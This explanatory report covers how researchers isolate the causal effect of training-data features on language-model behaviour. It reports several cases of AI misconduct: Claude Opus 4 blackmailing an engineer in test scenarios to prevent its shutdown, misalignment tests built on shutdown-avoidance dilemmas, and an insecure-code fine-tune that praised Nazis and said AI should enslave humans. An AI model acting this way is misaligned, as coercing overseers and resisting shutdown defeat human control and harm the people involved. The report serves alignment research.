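# Isolating the effect of training-data features on AI behaviour by controlled variation

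## What it means to isolate the effect of a training-data feature

To find out which features of training text affect a language model's behaviour, researchers train models on datasets that differ in one chosen respect, keep everything else the same or leave it to chance, and compare how the trained models behave. This works like a clinical trial, with models in place of patients. A training-data feature can be any property of the data that someone can describe, such as its topic, format, tone or source, how often something occurs in it, or even what its author intended.

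Whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave, for example, became a practical question in 2025 for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to prevent its own shutdown, at rates of up to 96% according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic later said the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Vermes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*).

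Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, began with three possible causes of the bad conduct. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training for other skills might have led to bad conduct as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chat, so that a model working on its own with software tools fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction. They now think the third was largely the cause.

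We cannot decide between these by comparing Anthropic's releases. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Anthropic changed too many things along the way. It trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test. From Opus 4.5 onward it used documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, stories about AIs that behave well, conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, and more varied practice tasks. The scores alone, 96% and then zero, don't show how much each change contributed.

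Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments. In one, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained without the stories. The stories lowered the rate of misconduct. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that adding such text helps, but weaker evidence that the older, darker stories caused the misconduct, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A direct test would be to train models from scratch with and without the suspect text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights).

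### Stages, recipes and measured behaviour

Developers train a model in stages, and the same text can have different effects depending on the stage in which it is used. Tice and colleagues, for example, began with pretraining, in which each model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining used a smaller, more selective mix of 50 billion tokens, with longer documents and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was preferable to the other. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a small dataset, and most low-budget experiments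 use it.

A model's training recipe is everything that determines the finished model: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), settings such as the learning rate, the order of the training stages, and the random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

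Researchers have to express behaviour as a number before they can compare it, and they usually use a rate on a fixed set of test items. Tice and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, generate 4,174 short scenarios from writings and podcasts on AI safety. Each scenario has two possible actions, one of which is harmful in a way that would be useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. A model that picks the harmful action in 1,000 of the scenarios has a misalignment rate of 24%. Trivial changes in wording and the order of the options affect models' answers, so the team put each question in eight formats and averaged the results.

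### The treatment effect

With a recipe and a measured behaviour in hand, it is possible to define exactly what an experiment is after. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, take the definition from the potential-outcomes framework, the standard language of causal inference in statistics:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

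Here $\psi$ (psi) is the training recipe. The treatment $a$ is a change to that recipe, such as adding a million stories about rogue machines, and $\emptyset$ is no change, the control. The outcome $y$ is the measured behaviour, here the misalignment rate. So $y(a)$ is the rate a model would have if trained with the stories, and $y(\emptyset)$ is the rate it would have without them. The vertical bar means "given", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over many repetitions of the training run. If models with the stories average 30% and models without them average 20%, the treatment effect $\tau$ (tau) is ten percentage points.

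The formula includes the recipe because the effect depends on it. The same stories might add ten points in one recipe and nothing in another that ends with heavier safety training.

The symbol $\emptyset$ also doesn't fully describe the control. Deleting all text about AI makes the dataset smaller. If the experimenter adds other text to keep the size constant, the treatment includes both the deletion and the added text, and the experiment measures their combined effect.

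The effect is defined as an expected value, rather than the difference between two models' scores, partly because training involves chance. König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe, so their average strictly covers only the variation that nobody controls. Most experimenters want to average over seeds too, because an effect that held for only one seed would be of little interest. Some researchers use *distributional* data attribution, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes as the study of how a dataset changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. This approach includes the randomness in what it studies, whereas earlier work treated it as a nuisance.

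Nobody can observe $y(a)$ and $y(\emptyset)$ in the same run, because a run has one dataset. Each training step changes the weights from which the next step starts, so no one can subtract the stories from the finished model to recover the model that would have existed without them. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For the same reason, a doctor cannot know how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) states formally that, in general, the data do not determine the effect on any individual unit. An average effect over many units can be determined if treatment is assigned randomly (or as good as randomly after accounting for known differences), both treatment and control occur, and one unit's treatment does not affect other units.

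Model researchers can get closer to observing the missing outcome than doctors can. Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, applied Holland's argument to language-processing systems and pointed to two assumptions under which a second trial can stand in for that outcome. The result must not depend on when the trial takes place, and the first trial must not affect the second. Trials on patients often violate both assumptions. A training run that starts afresh from the same code and initial weights satisfies them fairly well, and the remaining differences are mostly chance variation, which more runs can average out. The obstacle is the cost of those runs. Even for a small model, one pretraining run in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip.

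Wankmüller's main complaint was that researchers would try a method in one or two systems and then recommend it for all, although the effect in one system can differ from the effect in general. To support the general claim, they would have to draw a random sample of systems, run each with and without the method, and average the differences. Few researchers have the resources for this, and a typical training-data experiment estimates $\tau$ for a single recipe.

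### What can receive a treatment

In a clinical trial, the unit that receives the treatment is the patient. Researchers running a training experiment have more choice of unit, and their choice determines how much the experiment costs and what kind of question it can answer.

The simplest unit is a whole training run. Only some runs include the stories, and each run contributes one value of $y$. This design suits the question about misbehaving AI because a misalignment rate is a property of a whole model. Its weakness is that each run is expensive and yields only one observation per behaviour.

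Experimenters can also divide the dataset into subsets, randomly choose which subsets go into each run, and train many models. Each subset is then present in some runs and absent from others, so every run provides information about all the subsets. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) defines data attribution as quantifying the influence of individual samples or subsets on model behaviour. Much of the work on data attribution relies on comparisons of this kind or on approximations that need less compute. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites work showing that influence functions, a popular way to approximate the effect of removing one example, can track a different quantity from the effect of actually retraining without it.

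The smallest unit is a single document within one run. A researcher flips a coin for each of several thousand documents, trains one model on those that came up heads, and then tests how well the model predicts the documents in each group. One run is enough because it contains thousands of treated and untreated units. However, this design only works for outcomes that can be measured separately for each document, such as how well the model has memorised it. It can't be used to study whether the model blackmails people, because that is an outcome of the one model all the documents share. Sharing a model also allows interference, where training on one document changes the outcome for another.

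### Four kinds of validity

An experiment might find a six-point difference between two models. People usually want to draw a causal conclusion from it that also applies to other models. König and colleagues, following a classification from the social sciences, divide this inference into four steps, each of which can fail on its own.

Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate from a finite sample, $\hat\beta$, is close to the true value $\beta$ that unlimited repetitions would give. If two runs of the same recipe often end up six points apart, a six-point gap between one model trained on the stories and one trained without them doesn't show that the stories had an effect.

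A real gap has internal validity if the feature caused it, that is, if $\beta = \tau$. The main threat is a confounder, a factor that varies along with the feature and could itself change the behaviour. For example, models whose data contain more text about rogue AI might misbehave more often because the companies that leave such text in also do less safety training. Random assignment removes this threat on average, because whether a model gets the text then doesn't depend on how much safety training its company does.

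A real effect can be limited to the setting in which the researcher found it. External validity is the condition that $\tau(a, y; \psi)$ for the recipe under study equals $\tau(a, y; \psi')$ for the recipe of interest. Stories that change the behaviour of a one-billion-parameter model may have no effect on a model several hundred times larger. This matters whenever a team uses a proxy model, which is a small model, or one trained with little compute, that stands in for a large one.

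Finally, a study has construct validity if its treatment and measurement match the question it is meant to answer. A team that wants to know how stories in pretraining affect a model, but fine-tunes a finished model on them to save money, is answering a different question. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where many studies fine-tune a model on private text several times over to estimate how much of it the model leaks. In pretraining, a model is normally trained on a document only once, early on, and largely forgets it, so the fine-tuning studies overestimate the leakage.

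In work on data, the second and fourth kinds are not always easy to tell apart. For example, a word filter might delete text about rogue AI and most science fiction along with it. An experiment with this filter does not show the effect of removing only the text about rogue AI, but there are two ways to describe the problem. One can call the missing fiction a confounder, or one can say that the experiment correctly measures the effect of the filter but that "removing text about rogue AI" is the wrong description of the filter. König and colleagues would lean towards the second description, since they regard a controlled experiment as internally valid by design and set aside whether a treatment matches its label.

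### Comparing released models

Developers have already trained hundreds of models, many of them free to download. An observational comparison takes these models as they are, records their features and benchmark scores, and looks for statistical relationships between the two. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this about as carefully as the available models allow. They acknowledged that studies that change one thing at a time are rigorous, but noted that they are expensive. They catalogued 92 openly available pretrained models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark scores from architecture and data composition as well as model size and amount of data. Including architecture and data composition improved the predictions by 3 to 28% over using size and amount of data alone. Models trained on a larger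 share of web text tended to score lower on truthfulness, and a share of 15 to 25% computer code seemed the best compromise between language tasks and programming tasks.

The finding on code agrees with earlier controlled experiments, which is reassuring. The finding on truthfulness is harder to interpret. Models trained on more web text may also differ in age, filtering or other ways, so the share of web text could predict truthfulness without causing the difference.

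König and colleagues argue generally against reading such relationships as effects, and their leading example of a confounder is calendar time. Newer models need less computing power to reach a given score, which could reflect better architectures or the changes in training data over the same years. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines one instance, using 56 models split at November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Around that date, developers had begun to mix instructions and exam-like questions into pretraining, or to choose their data by its effect on benchmark scores.

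Comparing old models with new ones to settle the question about rogue AI has the same problem. The amount of online writing about AI has presumably grown since chatbots became popular, but safety training has changed over the same period, so the comparison could not separate their effects.

Small sample size is another difficulty. A recipe's data mixture alone can have thousands of components, but fewer than a hundred models have usable documentation. Researchers therefore drop most of the features and assume simple relationships among the rest. Liu and colleagues sorted pretraining data into broad classes, such as web, code, books, reference works and academic text. Stories about rogue machines would be spread over at least two of these classes, so no analysis at that level could isolate their effect. Pooling models from many families enlarges the sample, but it gives an average over recipes,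 which may be wrong for any particular one.

Developers also leave much about their training data undisclosed. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria. Only three releases met the criterion for reporting which domains the pretraining data came from, and only two met the one for reporting languages. The criteria are strict, and some of the other releases disclosed partial information. Disclosure is not clearly improving either. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in its family, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. Liu and colleagues worked around missing data by generating text from each model without a prompt and classifying it as an indicator of what the training data contained. It was a good indicator of the share of web text, with a correlation of 0.92 to the documented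 figures, but a weaker one of stylistic features.

Researchers can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded. Selection also biases comparisons, since some companies test many variants in private and publish the best score, which makes their training recipes look better than they are.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues learned more by intervening than they could have from the records alone. They fine-tuned all 56 models on the same exam-like material, and the score gap between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests. Then they took older models, gave exam-like training to one copy of each and none to the other, and reproduced the original gap, at 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. That second step is a controlled experiment, and it provides much of the evidence for their conclusion that newer models score higher mainly because they have practised the task. König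 and colleagues caution that the fine-tuning shifts the question from what pretraining did for a model to how readily the model adapts to a test.

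## Pretraining runs that differ in one data feature

Researchers who train their own models can avoid most of these confounders because they control the whole training process. The most direct way to estimate the effect of a data feature in pretraining is to pretrain two models on corpora (bodies of training text) that differ only in that feature.

The experimenter has to define the feature precisely enough for software to find it in hundreds of billions of tokens. "Text about AI", for example, has to be defined by a list of words or an automatic classifier. The experimenter then chooses whether to remove such text, which shows how the natural amount of it affects a model, or to add more, which shows the effect of an unusually large amount.

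Removing text and adding text both have side effects. Removal leaves a gap, and whatever fills it becomes part of the treatment. Text from elsewhere brings its own topics and style. Repeating some of the remaining text avoids that but makes the training data less varied. Adding text either lengthens the run or replaces other text. No filler is completely neutral, so experimenters look for one whose side effects are unlikely to matter for the behaviour they are studying.

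Everything else should stay the same: the number of tokens, the order of the documents, the settings, the later stages of training and the final test. Order is harder to preserve than it sounds because models train on text in batches, and deleting one document can shift every document after it into a different position.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when someone tells it that it is an AI. They filtered out this text with a blocklist, which removed any document containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine or similar entity with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". They wanted the list to catch all 230 documents about hostile machines in a sample they had labelled by hand, while removing less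 than 10% of the corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They replaced the removed text with random repeats of the remaining text, so the filtered model still trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, of which 453.5 billion were unique.

For the opposite treatment, the team had several language models write new documents. Of the 4,174 test scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety. For each of these, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the harmful option, and about as many in which it takes the good one. Each document gives the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook, and the team deliberately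 produced no documents for them.

This gave four main models: one trained on the unfiltered corpus, one on the filtered corpus, and two on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents showing either bad or good conduct. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. All four then went through identical post-training. The team also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining. The table shows the percentage of times the models chose the harmful option. The post-trained models had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

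| Training text | Before post-training: article questions | Before post-training: textbook questions | After post-training: article questions | After post-training: textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
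| Bad conduct added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Good conduct added in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |

Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the rate on the article questions from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, removing text about AI lowered the rate from 40% to 22%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 6%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training left it at 40%.

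Each question has two options, so a model that answered at random would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% shows a slight preference for the good option, and the rise to 51% removes that preference. The falls to 31% and 9% are much clearer changes in behaviour.

After post-training, the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions fell to 34% and the filtered model's to 28%, which narrowed the gap between them from 14 points to 6. The model with added documents about good conduct stayed at 9%. The model with added documents about bad conduct fell to 21%, well below the unfiltered model. This last result counts against the idea that text about misbehaving AI simply makes models misbehave.

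### What each comparison holds fixed

The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models comes closest to testing whether existing writing about AI does harm, but the two corpora differ in more than stories about rogue machines. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI and much that is barely about AI, including articles on software, ecology and the military. One deleted document was a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University.

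Another difference is that the filtered model's pretraining included 46.5 billion tokens of repeated text, about a tenth of what remained after filtering. To measure the effect of the repetition, one could delete 9.3% of the corpus at random, refill it with repeats in the same way, and train another model. Tice and colleagues did not include such a model, and nobody has checked the effect directly. Still, it would be surprising if repeating a tenth of the text reduced harmful choices by 14 points, and the filtered model's average on seven ordinary ability tests was only one point lower than the unfiltered model's.

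A more serious possibility is that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs facing serious decisions, so it may have answered as it would for any other character. Its results on a personality questionnaire fit this idea. When told that it was an AI, it gave answers closer to chance than the other models did, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suggest that it poorly understood how an AI system should behave. They therefore measured the effect of removing nearly everything about AI, and a filter that removed only the hostile portrayals might do better or worse.

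The two models trained with synthetic documents also differ from the unfiltered model in ways other than how the AIs in those documents behave. They trained on several billion tokens of machine-written text about a narrow set of dilemmas, which the team listed as added to the original 500 billion tokens rather than replacing some of them. They also trained on the rest of the corpus in a different order. For the unfiltered model, the team reused pretraining from an earlier project on data filtering to save the cost of another run.

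A comparison between the two synthetic conditions avoids several of these problems, since they share topics, formats and quantity. Suppose that $s$ is the effect of adding any such documents, whatever the AIs in them do, and that $b$ and $g$ are the further effects of showing bad and good conduct. If the effects simply add up, the rates $R$ of the unfiltered, bad-conduct and good-conduct models are related as follows:

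$$R_{\text{bad}} - R_{\text{unfiltered}} = s + b$$

$$R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{unfiltered}} = s + g$$

$$R_{\text{bad}} - R_{\text{good}} = b - g$$

The shared effect $s$ cancels in the last line. Before post-training, the difference between bad and good conduct was 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. After post-training, the differences were 12 and 7 points. This is the experiment's best evidence that models are influenced by what AIs do in their training text, beyond the fact that AIs appear in it. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good examples helping.

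The shared effect may also explain why the bad-conduct model ended up below the unfiltered one. Perhaps any detailed discussion of AIs facing such dilemmas gives a model concepts that post-training can later use, even when the AIs choose badly. Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation, citing other work in which early exposure to undesirable text made undesirable behaviour easier to train away. If this explanation is right, $s$ would be negative after post-training and large enough to outweigh $b$.

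The midtraining-only versions complicate this explanation. They are more tightly controlled than the main comparisons because they started from the same pretrained weights as the unfiltered model and differed from it only in the last 50 billion tokens before post-training. In these runs, the documents about bad conduct had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 67% on the article questions and from 40% to 60% on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model was still worse than the unfiltered one on the article questions, at 42% against 34%. These runs are better evidence than the main comparisons on the narrow question of whether text about misbehaving AI can make a model misbehave.

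These results don't settle what such text does when it is spread throughout training, as it is in ordinary web data. The model that received the bad examples throughout became markedly less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those examples in its data hadn't changed. The team found no obvious fault in the set-up that would explain this.

Chance might explain some of these differences. Each condition had only one run, and the published error bars cover variation between prompt formats, not between runs (a later section discusses the difference). On PIQA, a two-option ability test of everyday physical reasoning, the unfiltered model scored 66%, while the models that received bad or good examples throughout training scored 54% and 55%. When the team added the good examples to the *filtered* corpus, the score was 66% again. It is hard to see why the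 same documents would lower the score by 11 points in one corpus and not at all in the other. The team mentions the reshuffled data order as a possible cause of such fluctuations. If chance or data order can move a score by 11 points, the six-point rise from adding bad examples throughout training is weak evidence of an effect. The 36-point fall from adding good ones seems much more reliable, especially because it appears on both sets of questions and again in the midtraining-only run.

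Adding good examples to the filtered corpus also lowered the rate on the article questions, to 4%. With these examples present, filtering changed the rate by only five percentage points. For a developer who wants a better-behaved model, adding text looks easier and more effective than removing it.

### How close the test is to the added text

The team generated the synthetic documents from the test questions, so the documents describe the same situations as the test. A model could therefore score well by learning which option goes with which situation, without any broader change in its behaviour. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason their documents worked better than other kinds of positive text. They also tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, and another set of stories about a virtuous character.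 Both did far less to improve the test results. However, the stories also contained less information about conduct per token, since much of fiction is scenery and plot. The experiment can't separate this explanation from similarity to the test.

The main evidence against this objection comes from the textbook questions. No documents described those scenarios, yet the documents about good conduct still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, which rules out simple memorisation of the answers. A weaker version of the objection is still possible. The same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets cover standard worries in AI safety, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. A model that had read millions of documents on those themes could recognise the approved answer without being any safer in other respects.

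A capable model can also easily recognise what the questions are testing. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the harmful option in under 1% of cases when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and in 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The team rightly presents this as a check that the questions have clear answers, but it also shows that the test measures what a model expects an AI to choose, which might differ from what the model would do in a long task with real tools.

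A further experiment showed a limit to the benefit. The team fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model developed emergent misalignment, meaning that this narrow training also led to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. None of the four pretraining conditions protected against it consistently.

Tice and colleagues list other limitations. Their models are too weak for realistic tests involving tools and long tasks. Their post-training had no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly covered misuse by people rather than AIs that deceive or seek power. More targeted safety training might shrink the differences further. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, described in a later section, has since tested the same approach on a model similar to o4-mini.

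### Editing the text behind particular facts

A full pretraining run is too expensive for many questions, and replacing a tenth of a corpus is an imprecise way to answer them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) proposed going back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and repeating only the next stretch of training with selected documents changed. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the training data, its order and many checkpoints.

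Their method has three stages. First the researcher selects test questions on which the model's behaviour changed at a particular point in training, for example facts that it got right for the first time. Then software searches the data from the period just before that point for documents that may have caused the change. Finally the researcher edits or replaces those documents and retrains from the earlier checkpoint. The learning rate, the remaining documents and their order stay the same, as does the saved state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that turns errors into changes to the weights. With $F$ for the average score on the selected questions, the estimated effect is

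$$\hat\tau = F(\text{retrained on edited data}) - F(\text{retrained on original data})$$

where both models start from the same checkpoint and each score is a mean over three to five repeated runs.

Retraining on the original data is important, even though the developers have already done that stretch of training once. Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the same stretch from the same starting point gave different results each time, which they attribute to dividing the work among many graphics processors. In one set of experiments, they selected exam questions that the model had just learned to answer, so the run used for selection had got all of them right by definition. New runs on the same unedited data got only 78% to 90% right. Comparing the edited runs with the original one would therefore have overstated the effect of the edits by 10 to 22 percentage points.

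The replacement documents were also well chosen. They came from the next stretch of the training data, which the model had not yet seen, so they added no repeats. For more than 96% of the documents, the replacement had exactly the same number of tokens, which kept the rest of the batch in place. This method would not work as well for a filter that covers the whole corpus, because there is no next stretch to take replacements from.

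Their first study tested whether a model learns a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" because it has just read documents that mention both names. They replaced all such documents, which made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total, depending on the model and the point in training. Accuracy on the newly learned facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, learning stopped completely, but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

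A change that large could damage a model in general ways, so they also tested facts they had not targeted, and accuracy on these hardly changed. In another check, they replaced the documents with ones that expressed the same kind of relation between other names, and the effect was about the same as with unrelated documents. The effect therefore depends on the particular pair of names, not on general practice with sentences about capital cities. They also measured how much each edit changed overall word frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing joint mentions changed them by at most 0.017, and removing all mentions by up to 0.096. Few other experimenters report how much else their treatment changed, and it would be useful if more did.

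For exam questions on science and general knowledge, pairs of names are not enough to find the relevant text. The team instead searched with BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, and with DPR, which compares numerical summaries of meaning. Replacing the 1,000 best matches per question lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points with BM25 and by 4 to 30 points with DPR. Even after the most effective edits, the models did far better than the baseline. Moving relevant documents earlier usually made models learn the answers sooner, although the smaller, one-billion-parameter model gained little on two of the three tests and lost slightly in one case.

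The results may be partial because the model learned some of each fact from earlier text that the team left alone, or pieced it together from several documents that don't individually contain it. The searches were also imprecise. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the matched documents, only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. An experiment like this tests the search method and the causal hypothesis together, so a weak effect could mean that either is wrong.

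The paper's most fine-grained edit avoids the filler problem. The models were better at working out which profession a pronoun referred to when the pronoun matched the stereotype for that profession. In documents that mentioned the relevant professions, the team changed only "he" to "she" or the reverse. This affected 5% to 12% of documents but less than 1% of tokens. The edit reduced this bias in both model sizes and in both directions, although the test sets were small, with 18 to 91 sentence pairs.

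All these interventions took place early in training and lasted 150 or 500 steps, so they show how text affects a model soon after the model is trained on it. Much of that effect might wear off over the rest of training, and other documents might supply the same fact later. The method also suits facts better than general conduct. One can search for documents that mention France and Paris, but it is much less clear which documents influence whether a model resists being shut down.

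### Invented categories in a small corpus

Earlier exposure is a problem for any experiment that uses real knowledge. Researchers can rule it out completely by training a model from scratch on text that contains nothing about the subject except what they add. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) did this in *LECAT* to find out how models learn that a category has a typical property, as in "airplanes are fast".

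The researchers began with an observational study of existing models, using 199 pairs of categories and properties. Models tended to apply a property less flexibly when a larger share of the training text stated it without context. But the correlations were weak, between −0.04 and −0.14, and none was statistically significant.

For the controlled version, they used TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, and invented two categories, valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. They removed "fast" and related words from the original stories so that the model could learn about these properties only from the text they added. They inserted stories about the categories at every hundredth position. Some stated the rule. Others described several valins who were all poor, or one who wasn't, or circumstances that made valins poorer or richer. Within each set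 of stories, the language model that wrote them had to use the same noun, verb and adjective for every type, which kept the vocabulary similar. The team trained models with 68 million parameters on each type of story separately, and on all types together in random order or from easy to hard.

To measure what a model had learned, they compared the probability it gave to the expected word with the probability it gave to its favourite word:

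$$G = \log p(\text{expected word}) - \log p(\text{most likely word})$$

The score is zero when the expected word is the model's top prediction and negative otherwise. A model that has learned the category should give "fast" a higher score after "pezzdens with new engines are" than after "pezzdens are". Adding a colour should make little or no difference, old engines should lower the score, and "slow pezzdens are" should lower it most. The team counted how often models ranked each neighbouring pair of these cases correctly.

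After training on bare statements of the rule, the model correctly scored the plain sentence at least as high as the sentence with an irrelevant detail in 90% of comparisons, but a helpful detail raised the score above that of the plain sentence in only 3%. Mun and colleagues interpret the first figure as evidence that the model preserved the general rule well. Both figures could also arise if the model had memorised the exact sentence, so that any change to it, relevant or not, lowered the score. Training on stories with circumstances had the opposite effect, with the model responding correctly to helpful details in 62% of comparisons but keeping the plain rule intact in only 35%. Training on stories about exceptions nearly erased the rule.

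The mixture of all types had the highest overall pass rate, at 51%, against about 47% for bald statements and 41% for exceptions. Random ordering would give 50%, so the overall rate is not very informative. The individual comparisons are much more useful because they show which distinctions each kind of text teaches. None of the models reliably distinguished a weakened case from a contradictory one; pass rates on that comparison ranged from 1% to 13%.

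Although the researchers chose every document in this corpus, they did not hold dataset size or repetition fixed. The models trained on one type of story went through their data four times, while the models trained on mixtures went through larger datasets once. Some of the advantage of the mixtures could therefore come from less repetition rather than from more variety in how the stories present the category. Filtering introduced the same confounder in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but here it would have been easy to remove, since training on each dataset took only about a day. The published intervals also measure variation between checkpoints late in training, not between runs with different seeds.

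Because the researchers controlled all the training data, they know how often pezzdens appeared in it and in what form, and that the model had no other source of information about them. But their model is much less like the ones people use. It has about a hundredth of the parameters of the models trained by Tice and colleagues, and by the end of training its stories scored about 4.7 out of 10 for grammar. The results also rest on two categories, with a handful of test sentences for each. In the observational part of the study, the relationships between data and learning varied with model size, so a finding at 68 million parameters could easily change in a larger model. How strongly a category and its property went together in the training text made no difference for models of up to 410 million parameters, but in the same family it was consistently associated with better learning from a billion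 parameters upwards.

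## Matched control datasets in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can train a new pair of models for each question. The datasets often have only a few thousand examples, so someone can write or check every one. This makes it practical to build a matched control, a dataset that matches the treatment dataset in everything except the feature under study.

Suppose a team wants to know whether training on harmful medical advice makes a model behave badly in general. The team collects several thousand health questions and writes two answers to each, one harmful and one sound, of similar length and style. It trains one copy of a model on the harmful answers and another on the sound ones, with identical settings, and then asks both copies about subjects other than medicine.

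The team compares the two copies with each other because comparing the first copy with the original model would mix the effect of the harm in the answers with the effects of further fine-tuning and of training on medical conversations in this format. Both copies share those other effects. If the effects simply add up, the shared ones cancel, as the shared effect of the synthetic documents did in the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues.

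Each match removes a rival explanation. Using the same number of examples and the same settings rules out the possibility that further training of any kind weakens a model's earlier safety training. Using the same prompts rules out subject matter as the cause of the difference, and using the same format rules out a habit such as answering everything in code. Length matters because longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so they may change a model more, whatever their content. If the two datasets differ in any of these respects, the team will mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the harm.

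### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used controls like these in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security vulnerability, with no comment or warning. They had removed any mention of security from the requests.

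The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

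Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted any remaining answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment.

Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, so fine-tuning on code in general is not the cause. In a follow-up experiment, the team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure and insecure code with five seeds each and tested it every ten steps. Early in training, the probability it gave to harmful options changed quickly with both datasets, and the two groups diverged only after about 40 steps. Without the secure-code models for comparison, the early change would have looked like an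 effect of the vulnerabilities.

A second possibility is that the insecure code simply undid the model's training to refuse harmful requests. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with such requests. These "jailbroken" models complied but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused them.

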